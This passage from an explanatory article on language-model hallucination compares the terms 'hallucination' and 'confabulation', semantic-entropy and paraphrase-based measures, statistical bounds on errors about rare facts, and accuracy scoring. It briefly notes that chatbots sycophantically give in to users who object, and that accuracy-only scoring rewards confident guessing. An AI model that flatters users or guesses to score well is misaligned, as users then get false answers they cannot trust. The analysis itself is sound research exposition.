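The argument has nonetheless won support. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers "confabulation" because psychologists use the term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in 2024 in its generative AI profile, a guide to managing the technology's risks. NIST uses the word for false content that a system presents confidently, including output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier. This definition covers faithfulness errors as well as factual ones, so it includes most of what researchers mean by "hallucination".

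*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for the word's growing popularity. It avoids suggesting that models have sensory experiences. It is more considerate toward people with mental illness and makes clear that there was no malicious intent. It also applies to healthy people, who often alter the details of a story when they retell it.

"Fabrication" is another candidate, and NIST mentions it as a colloquial synonym. It avoids reference to illness but can suggest that someone made the material up on purpose. The University of Cape Town's course *What is a Mind* explains that the word "confabulation" exists to separate sincere false accounts from lies and deliberate fabrications. NIST also notes a complaint that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines.

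### Objections to "confabulation"

That complaint applies to "confabulation" as well. Sui and colleagues concede that both words come from psychiatry and liken models to people. Hatem and colleagues debated the choice with Brender in letters to *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023. According to Sui and colleagues, the letter writers weighed the stigma attached to "hallucination" against the human qualities that "confabulation" ascribes to a model. Switching to "confabulation" probably wouldn't reduce the stigma. Confabulation is a symptom of Alzheimer's disease and of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder common among people with alcoholism, so the change would shift the unwelcome comparison with chatbots to a different group of patients.

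The word also suggests that something has broken. Clinical confabulation usually follows brain damage, and the 13 healthy people Dalla Barba and colleagues tested alongside their patients confabulated only sporadically. But a model that invents a birthday probably never learned the date, and it is working as its training shaped it to.

Supporters of the term can answer that confabulation is also part of normal memory. Berríos proposes that everyone has some capacity for telling inaccurate stories, and that it varies across the population as height does. If so, the word need not imply damage. But broadening its meaning makes it less medically precise, and that precision was a large part of its appeal.

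A further objection is that patients who confabulate believe their stories. Some act on them, which Schnider regards as a sign of conviction. One dentist, for example, kept leaving the hospital because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic. If models can't hallucinate because they have no experiences, it's hard to see how they could be convinced of anything as this dentist was. They also have no personal past to misremember.

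Patients and chatbots also respond differently to correction. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients as having a great feeling of rightness and strongly resisting the truth. Chatbots often do the opposite, since sycophancy can make them give in to a user who objects.

The most practical objection to replacing "hallucination" is that it is already the dominant term in both research and the media, as Berberette and colleagues acknowledge, although they want to abandon it. According to Sui and colleagues, computer scientists who use "confabulation" commonly treat it as a synonym for "hallucination". Those who have tried to give "confabulation" its own measurable definition have chosen conflicting ones.

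Switching to "confabulation" would also leave the main difficulty with "hallucination", deciding which statements count as one. The people who disagreed about whether Google's account of the nonexistent *Encanto* sequel was a hallucination would have disagreed in the same way about whether it was a confabulation. The argument from perception is a good reason not to take "hallucination" literally, but it doesn't help resolve such disagreements.

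Berberette and colleagues propose six psychological terms for different kinds of error, rather than a single replacement term. The six include confabulation and the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. They apply the availability heuristic to models that draw heavily on information repeated often in the training data. This is closer to habits confabulation than their definition of "confabulation" is, which covers any confident but misleading output a model produces while trying to fulfill a request.

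### Confabulation as storytelling

Sui and colleagues also prefer the word for a more unusual reason. People who lack information often make sense of a situation by turning what they do know into a coherent story. Sui and colleagues define confabulation in a model as a similar "narrative impulse", which produces plausible fiction when details are missing. They argue that developers who try to eliminate every confabulation could lose something valuable, because stories help people communicate and understand complicated matters.

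To test whether false answers are more like stories, the researchers trained a program to score any text between 0 and 1, using Reddit posts that experts had labeled as stories or not. They then applied it to three collections of dialogue in which each reply was already labeled for accuracy.

| Collection | Source of the hallucinated replies | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, accurate |
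|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies were more like stories in all three collections, but this is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The largest difference in the table was in FaithDial, where people wrote the replies, so it isn't evidence about language models. In HaluEval, the only collection whose hallucinated replies all came from a chatbot, the difference was just 0.017.

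Sui and colleagues also found that replies with higher story scores were more coherent. The relationship was statistically significant across about 65,000 replies but extremely weak, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Even a strong relationship would not have shown that the falsehoods were useful, because a true anecdote can be just as coherent and story-like.

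## Two conflicting ways to measure confabulation

Two papers define confabulation by how a model answers when asked the same question many times. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) counts an error as a confabulation if the answer changes when the question is repeated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as a confabulation if the answer stays wrong however the question is worded. The two definitions often classify the same error differently, although Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford helped write both papers.

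### Answers that change between attempts

Farquhar and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random numbers used in sampling. In their example, a model was given the same prompt repeatedly, asking what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutant of the same protein.

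They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically. They also exclude false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward. In their view, these errors have other causes and need separate treatment.

To find confabulations, they measure semantic entropy, which is high when a model's answers are spread over many meanings. The calculation has three steps:

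1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore share a group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model's answer to question $x$ has the meaning $c$. The simplest estimate is the share of sampled answers that have that meaning. An estimate that also uses the model's token probabilities gave similar results.

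Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as 3 July four times, 15 June three times and 1 January three times. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

This is nearly the maximum for three groups, which is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Ten different dates would give 2.30. If the model instead answers 3 July all ten times, the single group has a probability of 1 and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. The model would also score 0 for naming Paris as the capital of France ten times, so the score can't be used to tell that 3 July is wrong.

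Without the grouping step, the method would measure as much uncertainty in ten phrasings of "Paris" as in ten different cities. But the grouping sometimes fails. When a model dated the launch of a British satellite TV service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as conflicting answers and flagged a correct date as a confabulation. The blog post that accompanied the paper, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), describes the opposite mistake. Asked what encephalitis inflames, a model gave both "brain" and "central nervous system", and the software grouped these different answers together.

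Farquhar and colleagues scored the method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The test counted every wrong answer as an error to find, including consistent ones that the method can't detect, so the method's success suggested that arbitrary errors made up a large share of those models' mistakes.

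Researchers still use "confabulation" in this sense. The April 2026 paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that are arbitrary or contradict one another when a model is asked the same question several times.

### Answers that stay wrong

Kim and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model expresses no uncertainty. They then ask whether the same model can produce the right answer at all. To find out, they reword the question without adding hints, change the instruction that accompanies it, and change the decoding settings, which control how random the sampling is. Each question then gets the first of these labels that fits:

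- **No hallucination:** the model answers the original question correctly.
- **Semantic illusion:** the original answer is wrong, but at least one other condition produces the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no condition produces the right answer, but under at least one of them the model declines to answer or says it is unsure.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a confident wrong answer under every condition.

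"Semantic illusion" is a psychology term for an error people make when they don't apply a fact they know. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues chose "confabulation" for the persistent errors because they take the clinical word to mean an error caused by a missing or inaccessible memory. That is only one of the medical theories of confabulation.

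The two definitions of confabulation agree in some cases and conflict in others:

| Error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Several different birthdays, all wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| A wrong drug target on one attempt, the right one on another | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer to every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
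| The same wrong answer whenever the question is repeated, but the right one after rewording | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Both groups associate confabulation with missing knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a model that lacks a fact to answer at random, while Kim and colleagues expect it never to give the right answer. A model that never learned someone's birthday will usually answer at random and also never give the right date.

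### What the labels predict

Kim and colleagues applied their labels to two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models had to rely on stored knowledge to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and short factual questions from SimpleQA, which have answers that are easy to check. The researchers prepared 30 paraphrases of each question, five decoding settings and three instructions that asked only for an answer. They then labeled the questions again after adding a fourth instruction, which included "If uncertain, say: I don't know".

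With ten paraphrases per question, the errors divided as follows:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus the invitation to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The invitation removed about nine in ten confabulations. A single "I don't know" under any of the conditions is enough to change the label, so this doesn't show that the models would usually have abstained if allowed to.

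The group then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. The seven that rely on the model's uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. With the second-round labels, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%. In the first round, these methods detected both kinds of error about equally well, missing 35.6% of semantic illusions and 34.2% of confabulations. In the second, they missed half of the few confabulations that remained. Methods that add outside knowledge did better at correction but still fixed only about 20% of confabulations, which suggests the added material often lacked the necessary fact.

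One objection is that confabulations are hard to correct by definition, because the label applies only to questions the model still gets wrong after every rewording. Kim and colleagues reply that the correction methods had no access to the rewordings, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This answers only part of the objection, because if a model has failed a question under every tested condition, any method that depends on the same model's knowledge is likely to fail too.

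Another of their conclusions is less secure. The uncertainty-based methods gave their highest hallucination scores to questions labeled "expressed uncertainty", which Kim and colleagues consider a failure because such responses aren't hallucinations. But the label describes a question, and the methods judged only the answer to the question's original wording. Most of the questions with this label in the second round had been labeled confabulations in the first, so the model's original answers to them were confident falsehoods that the methods were right to flag.

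### An audit of the research

Kim and colleagues also checked how other researchers handle these distinctions. They collected all 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error and 40% as any factual error. Another 21% defined it as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as separate from estimating uncertainty.

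These categories are coarse. The audit files *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although that paper's definition excludes some false statements.

About 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge or retraining. Roughly three-quarters of those had not checked whether the errors persisted after rewording. If many of the errors were semantic illusions, a simpler remedy might have worked.

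The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, before telling them about the new labels. All but one thought that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done this in their own work. Nineteen said that whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it is among the most important distinctions for classifying hallucinations. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that researchers value this distinction more than their publications indicate.

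### Can rewording show what a model knows?

The labels depend on how many paraphrases the researchers test. If an extra paraphrase produces the right answer, an error labeled a confabulation becomes a semantic illusion, and later failures cannot reverse the change. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of errors where the knowledge is out of reach. They found that ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30, so this dependence is manageable in practice.

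Luck is a further problem, because one right answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 450 attempts at each question. If a model knew nothing about a birthday and drew a date at random each time, it would name the right one at least once with a probability of

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{450} \approx 0.71$$

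Real guesses repeat far more often than this, so the true risk for birthdays is probably much lower. But the risk rises when a question has only a few plausible answers. In the study's typical semantic illusion, the right answer appeared for only 17% of paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Some of these right answers may be facts the models can recall only with the right prompt, and others may be lucky guesses.

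The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can have a fact stored and still never state it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal computations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, and the study used only one wording per question. Even so, anyone who judged only by the model's answers would take these errors for confabulations.

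This matters more for larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its test, and that many errors came from failures to recall them. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled a substantial fraction of the facts they had missed. Kim and colleagues' three basic instructions all asked for only the answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. A stronger model allowed to do so might correctly answer many of the questions that led to confabulations in their study, without any new information.

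### Consistent errors and atypical cases

A model that gives the usual answer to an unusual question may give it every time, in which case semantic entropy won't detect the error. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." OATML says the errors the method misses include those of a model whose training doesn't apply to a new setting. This description reasonably fits a model that applies ordinary advice about short trips to a trip that requires a car.

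Consistent errors are not rare. In one experiment described in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn hallucinations".

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that had the same meaning in all of 15 samples from errors that varied. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.92 at telling Llama 3.1 8B's varying errors from its right answers, but only 0.52 for the consistent errors. That drop follows almost directly from how they selected the errors. Their comparison of nine models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights, is more informative. Varying errors became much less common as the models grew, while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased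 slightly. If this trend continues, confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense will account for a shrinking share of errors.

Post-training also makes answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question from two versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. On such questions, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

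Hu and colleagues examined how well detectors identified the wrong choices in their test with pairs of similar scientists. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.528. When they kept only the questions for which the model knew the relevant fact about each scientist, the AUROC fell to 0.518. SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares repeated answers, reached 0.580 on the full set. Three detectors that use the model's internal computations scored between 0.569 and 0.657.

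A score near 0.5 means that the model's wrong answers varied about as much as its right ones. The score alone doesn't show whether both varied a lot or a little, but Hu and colleagues report that the errors were often confident. Repeating the question therefore gave almost no warning of an error, even when the model had the knowledge to answer correctly.

Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, whether a wrong answer to the car-wash question counts as a confabulation depends on how consistently the model gives it. Many models in Wunderlich's tests recommended walking in all ten runs. If only the recommendation counts as the meaning, those answers have a semantic entropy of zero and are not confabulations. Kimi K2.5 made the same mistake in five of its ten runs, which gives an entropy of 0.69, so its wrong answers would count as confabulations.

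Under Kim and colleagues' definition, the label depends on which rewordings someone tries. Jo's instruction to describe the situation and task first usually produced the right answer without adding any facts, so the error is arguably a semantic illusion. But most of the open-weight models that Li and colleagues examined favored walking under every wording. Someone who tried only those wordings and always took the more probable word as the answer would have to call the errors confabulations, even though the models had all the information they needed.

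This happens because Kim and colleagues designed their test for single facts and count only answers to other versions of the same question as evidence of knowledge. A model's correct answer that a car must be present to be washed doesn't count, because it answers a different question. The psychological idea of a semantic illusion is broader and fits these errors better, since it requires only that the person knows the fact and fails to use it.

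Detecting consistent errors requires information beyond the model's repeated answers. A second model can help when the two make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. A second model would be less useful for the car-wash question, which many models got wrong in the same way.

Checking against documents worked far better in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A fact-checking program given both scientists' full profiles reached an AUROC of 0.987, although the other detectors lacked that information. For the car-wash question, a checker would instead have to infer how to get there from the need to wash the car.

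## Errors about facts that training data hardly contains

Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology offer a statistical explanation for why models produce errors such as wrong birthdays. Some kinds of fact follow no pattern, and the training text leaves many of them out. A model that has learned to predict such text well will guess the missing facts, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong.

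The argument covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from rules or from other facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. But anyone who knows how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere. Birthdays are also arbitrary, as is the year *The Shining* came out, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).

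The argument has three premises:

1. The training text lacks many arbitrary facts, and the share of one-off facts (those that appear in it exactly once) shows roughly how often new text will state a missing one.
2. A calibrated model states things that were not in its training text about as often as new text does.
3. Far more of these unseen statements are false than true, and nothing in the training text helps to tell them apart.

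It follows that a calibrated model will state falsehoods about as often as new text states missing facts.

### Estimating what is missing

The first premise relies on the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a collection contains ten statements, some of them repeated. Statement A appears four times, B three times, and C, D and E once each. Three of the ten appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement will be new is 3/10.

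To see why, suppose one of the ten statements is removed at random. The other nine still include its fact if it was a copy of A or B, but not if it was C, D or E. The removed statement therefore has a three in ten chance of being new to someone who has read only the rest. The estimate divides the three one-off facts by the ten statements rather than by the five different facts, so "the share of one-off facts" is 30% here, not 60%.

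A model trained on this collection could avoid falsehoods by repeating only A to E. But it would then give zero probability to statements that make up about 30% of new text, and the pretraining penalty for that is infinite. A model is calibrated if its probability for a statement matches, on average, how often people write it. A calibrated model puts about 30% of its probability on statements outside the collection. If nearly all the plausible unseen statements are false, it will be wrong about 30% of the time.

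Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of one-off facts, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The last term is about 2.2 for ten documents, which makes the bound useless for the example above, but it falls to 0.0007 for 100 million documents.

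The proof assumes that every document contains at most one fact and that all the training text is true. It also assumes that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although a weaker version allows some variation. In the proof, the model generates text without a prompt.

In general, the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that memorizes every fact in its training text and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. Its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts that appear only once in that text.

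### Generating an answer and checking one

In their April 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They compare generating a statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

The judging task uses a mixture of examples. Half are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{E}$ of plausible ones. Any language model can do this task if someone reads off its probabilities. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and as an "error" otherwise. Theorem 1 then relates the two tasks:

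$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

In words, the share of errors among the statements a model generates is at least twice its error rate on the "is it valid?" task, minus two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid statements to errors. The second, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text.

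The theorem works because a calibrated model gives the statements at or below the threshold the same total probability as they have in the source. Each valid statement there has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and there are few valid statements, so errors must take up nearly all of the rest. The factor of two appears because valid statements make up only half of the judging task.

Consider one person whose birthday the training text never mentions, and suppose that the only valid response is the right date. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, which is just below the threshold, and every date therefore counts as an "error". That verdict is correct for the 364 wrong dates and incorrect for the right one. Since the right date makes up half of the examples, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is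 above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is

$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{364} \approx 0.99725$$

The model's true error rate is 364/365, or about 0.99726, so the bound is almost exact.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. Suppose the text gives the date 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%. A model that matches these proportions without knowing the date will name a random date 90% of the time, so about 89.8% of its responses will be wrong. If it always abstained, it would never be wrong, but $\delta$ would rise from 0 to 0.9 and the bound would fall to just below zero. Under the theorem, a model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining, but only if it abstains more often than "I don't know" appears in its training text.

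Kalai and colleagues use Theorem 1 to derive a bound for arbitrary facts in general. The proof, in their supplement, relies on the fact that if the training text never mentions someone's birthday, training would have produced the same model whatever the date was. The right date might as well be drawn at random after training, so no model can do better than chance at matching it.

The resulting rule is that if 20% of birthday facts are one-off, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts $\delta$ and some other terms. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the other terms lower this minimum to about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million. The rule also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it, so users who ask mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

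### How well the premises hold

The evidence for calibration is good but indirect. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often its answers were right, but the match was worse afterwards. Kalai and Vempala note that their proof uses a different kind of calibration, which concerns whole pieces of information and is impractical to compute for many models. Theorem 1 needs only the weaker condition that $\delta$ is small, and anyone with samples of the training text and of the model's output can estimate $\delta$.

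Post-training usually makes a model less calibrated, so the bounds apply to base models and not directly to chatbots. The bounds still show why a chatbot starts out with a tendency to guess, which post-training then has to remove. Scoring that rewards guessing makes that tendency harder to remove.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that making a model less calibrated is not enough to avoid errors. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the error rate depends on how much probability the model puts on statements outside its training text. Suppose that at most 1,000 statements of some kind are true, and that a million plausible ones are absent from the training text. Each of the million then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. A model that puts 30% of its probability on them will state falsehoods at an expected rate of at least 29.97%, whether it spreads that 30% widely or concentrates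 it on one statement.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out learning from patterns. Under that assumption, a correct sum missing from the training text would be as doubtful as an incorrect one. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework defines truth only as whether a statement can occur in the source of the training text. Their experiment used very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of a model's output that was new closely tracked the share that judges rejected, but the judges decided only whether the text could be a review, not whether it was true.

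Real facts are often partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala mention, for example, people who eat the same lunch every day. A model that learned such habits would make fewer errors about lunches than the bound for purely arbitrary facts implies.

The assumption that the training text contains no errors looks unrealistic, but it mostly strengthens the argument, since a model also trained on falsehoods would probably make more errors. Other simplifications could weaken it. For example, Kalai and Vempala concede that real documents each contain many facts, which might make models hallucinate less than their bound requires.

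Theorem 1 also depends on the number of plausible errors. A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so the correction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ equals 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. The definition of "plausible" also excludes gibberish, which explains why early language models that chose each word from the previous two were not known for hallucinating, since most of their output made too little sense to be plausible.

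### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do claim this in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using the broad definition that counts even a wrong sum as a hallucination.

Their proof uses diagonalization. It starts with a table that has a row for every model and a column for every question. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all the models higher in the table, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

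This shows that there is a set of correct answers that every model in the table would get partly wrong, but not that the facts people ask about form such a set. Xu and colleagues also give tasks that current models must fail, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. There are more than a million such strings at length 20, and the number doubles with each extra character, but few people would call an incomplete list a hallucination. The proof does not cover models that get outside help, such as a search engine or a database.

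OpenAI replied in September 2025 that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The accompanying preprint describes a system that never hallucinates. The system answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

Xu and colleagues had already conceded that a model that never answers never hallucinates, so the dispute is largely about whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts it as one, using the example of a model asked for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Silence or refusal does fail to complete that task, but a refusal is not a false statement, and most people who worry about hallucination are worried about false statements.

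OpenAI's system is a fair counterexample to the claim of inevitability, but it would make a poor chatbot. In practice, it matters more how much a model can answer without making errors. The preprint cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model can avoid false statements by abstaining, but it then answers fewer questions.

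Another objection to the diagonal argument is that infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that suitable training methods and enough good data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired. They conclude that the diagonal argument cannot explain the failures people encounter in practice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (November 2025) still uses the argument to call hallucination pervasive.

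Suzuki and colleagues' objection is convincing, but "enough" data may be far more than anyone can collect. More text also does not necessarily reduce the share of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which can leave a repeated fact with only one appearance.

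### Experiments with rare facts

Outsiders can rarely count the facts that appear only once in a commercial model's training text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore trained small models on data they assembled themselves, which let them control how often each fact appeared.

Their simplest models, called bigram models, choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 movie records and then generated 10,000 of its own. A record listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

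This supports the claim that one-off facts lead to errors, but the error rate was about half the share of one-off facts. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an exact formula and found that the coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data. If a model's calibration is unknown, we therefore can't reliably infer from 20% one-off facts that at least 20% of its answers will be errors.

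In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models hallucinated less and learned faster when this share was lower. Miao and Kearns note that this agrees with a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues, in which models learned facts faster from data where some facts appeared much more often than others.

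They also tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination, as the bound suggests it could. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training the smallest T5 model, miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40%. For the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition near the end increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

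Even the 40% reduction would be of limited use in a chatbot. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model generated without being asked a question, so it could improve by keeping to facts it had learned well, whereas a chatbot's user chooses the subject. When the researchers asked the T5 model for specific facts, its accuracy stayed roughly where it was before the repetition, while ordinary training continued to improve it.

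The journal that published these controlled tests on small models lists Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers. The tests are good evidence that rare facts can cause hallucination, but they do not show what share of a current chatbot's errors rare facts cause. Many errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for instance, are failures to recall facts the models had stored, according to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*.

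### Errors about well-documented facts

Invented references are hard to explain with the theory. Authors list their publications on personal pages and résumés, and other writers cite them, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet chatbots became notorious for making references up, and a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Kalai and Vempala say that their analysis gives no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else.

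Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning models that cannot represent a pattern or have not learned it well. Their example is a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model must assign the same probabilities to the possible next words in both. It will be wrong at least half the time on average, however many examples it has learned from.

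Theorem 1 still applies to errors like these, but it doesn't explain why a model would give the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. OpenAI's preprint briefly lists some further causes, including falsehoods in the training text, problems that are too hard to compute, and prompts that differ from the training text, such as a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Answering that question or the car-wash question takes only common knowledge, so the share of one-off facts gives no reason to expect an error on either.

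## Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a good answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of comparing models discourages this. Developers look mainly at accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, and a model that always guesses will usually score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure.

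### The arithmetic of guessing

When a test is graded on accuracy alone, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average. Even a randomly guessed birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores slightly more on average than abstaining. Guessing never lowers the score, so a model trained purely for accuracy should always guess.

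A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

With a penalty of 1, the 30% answer scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average. With a penalty of 3, it scores $0.3 - 2.1 = -1.8$. Abstaining still scores 0, so it is now the better choice. Answering pays only if the expected score is above zero, which gives a threshold $t$:

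$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 30% answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

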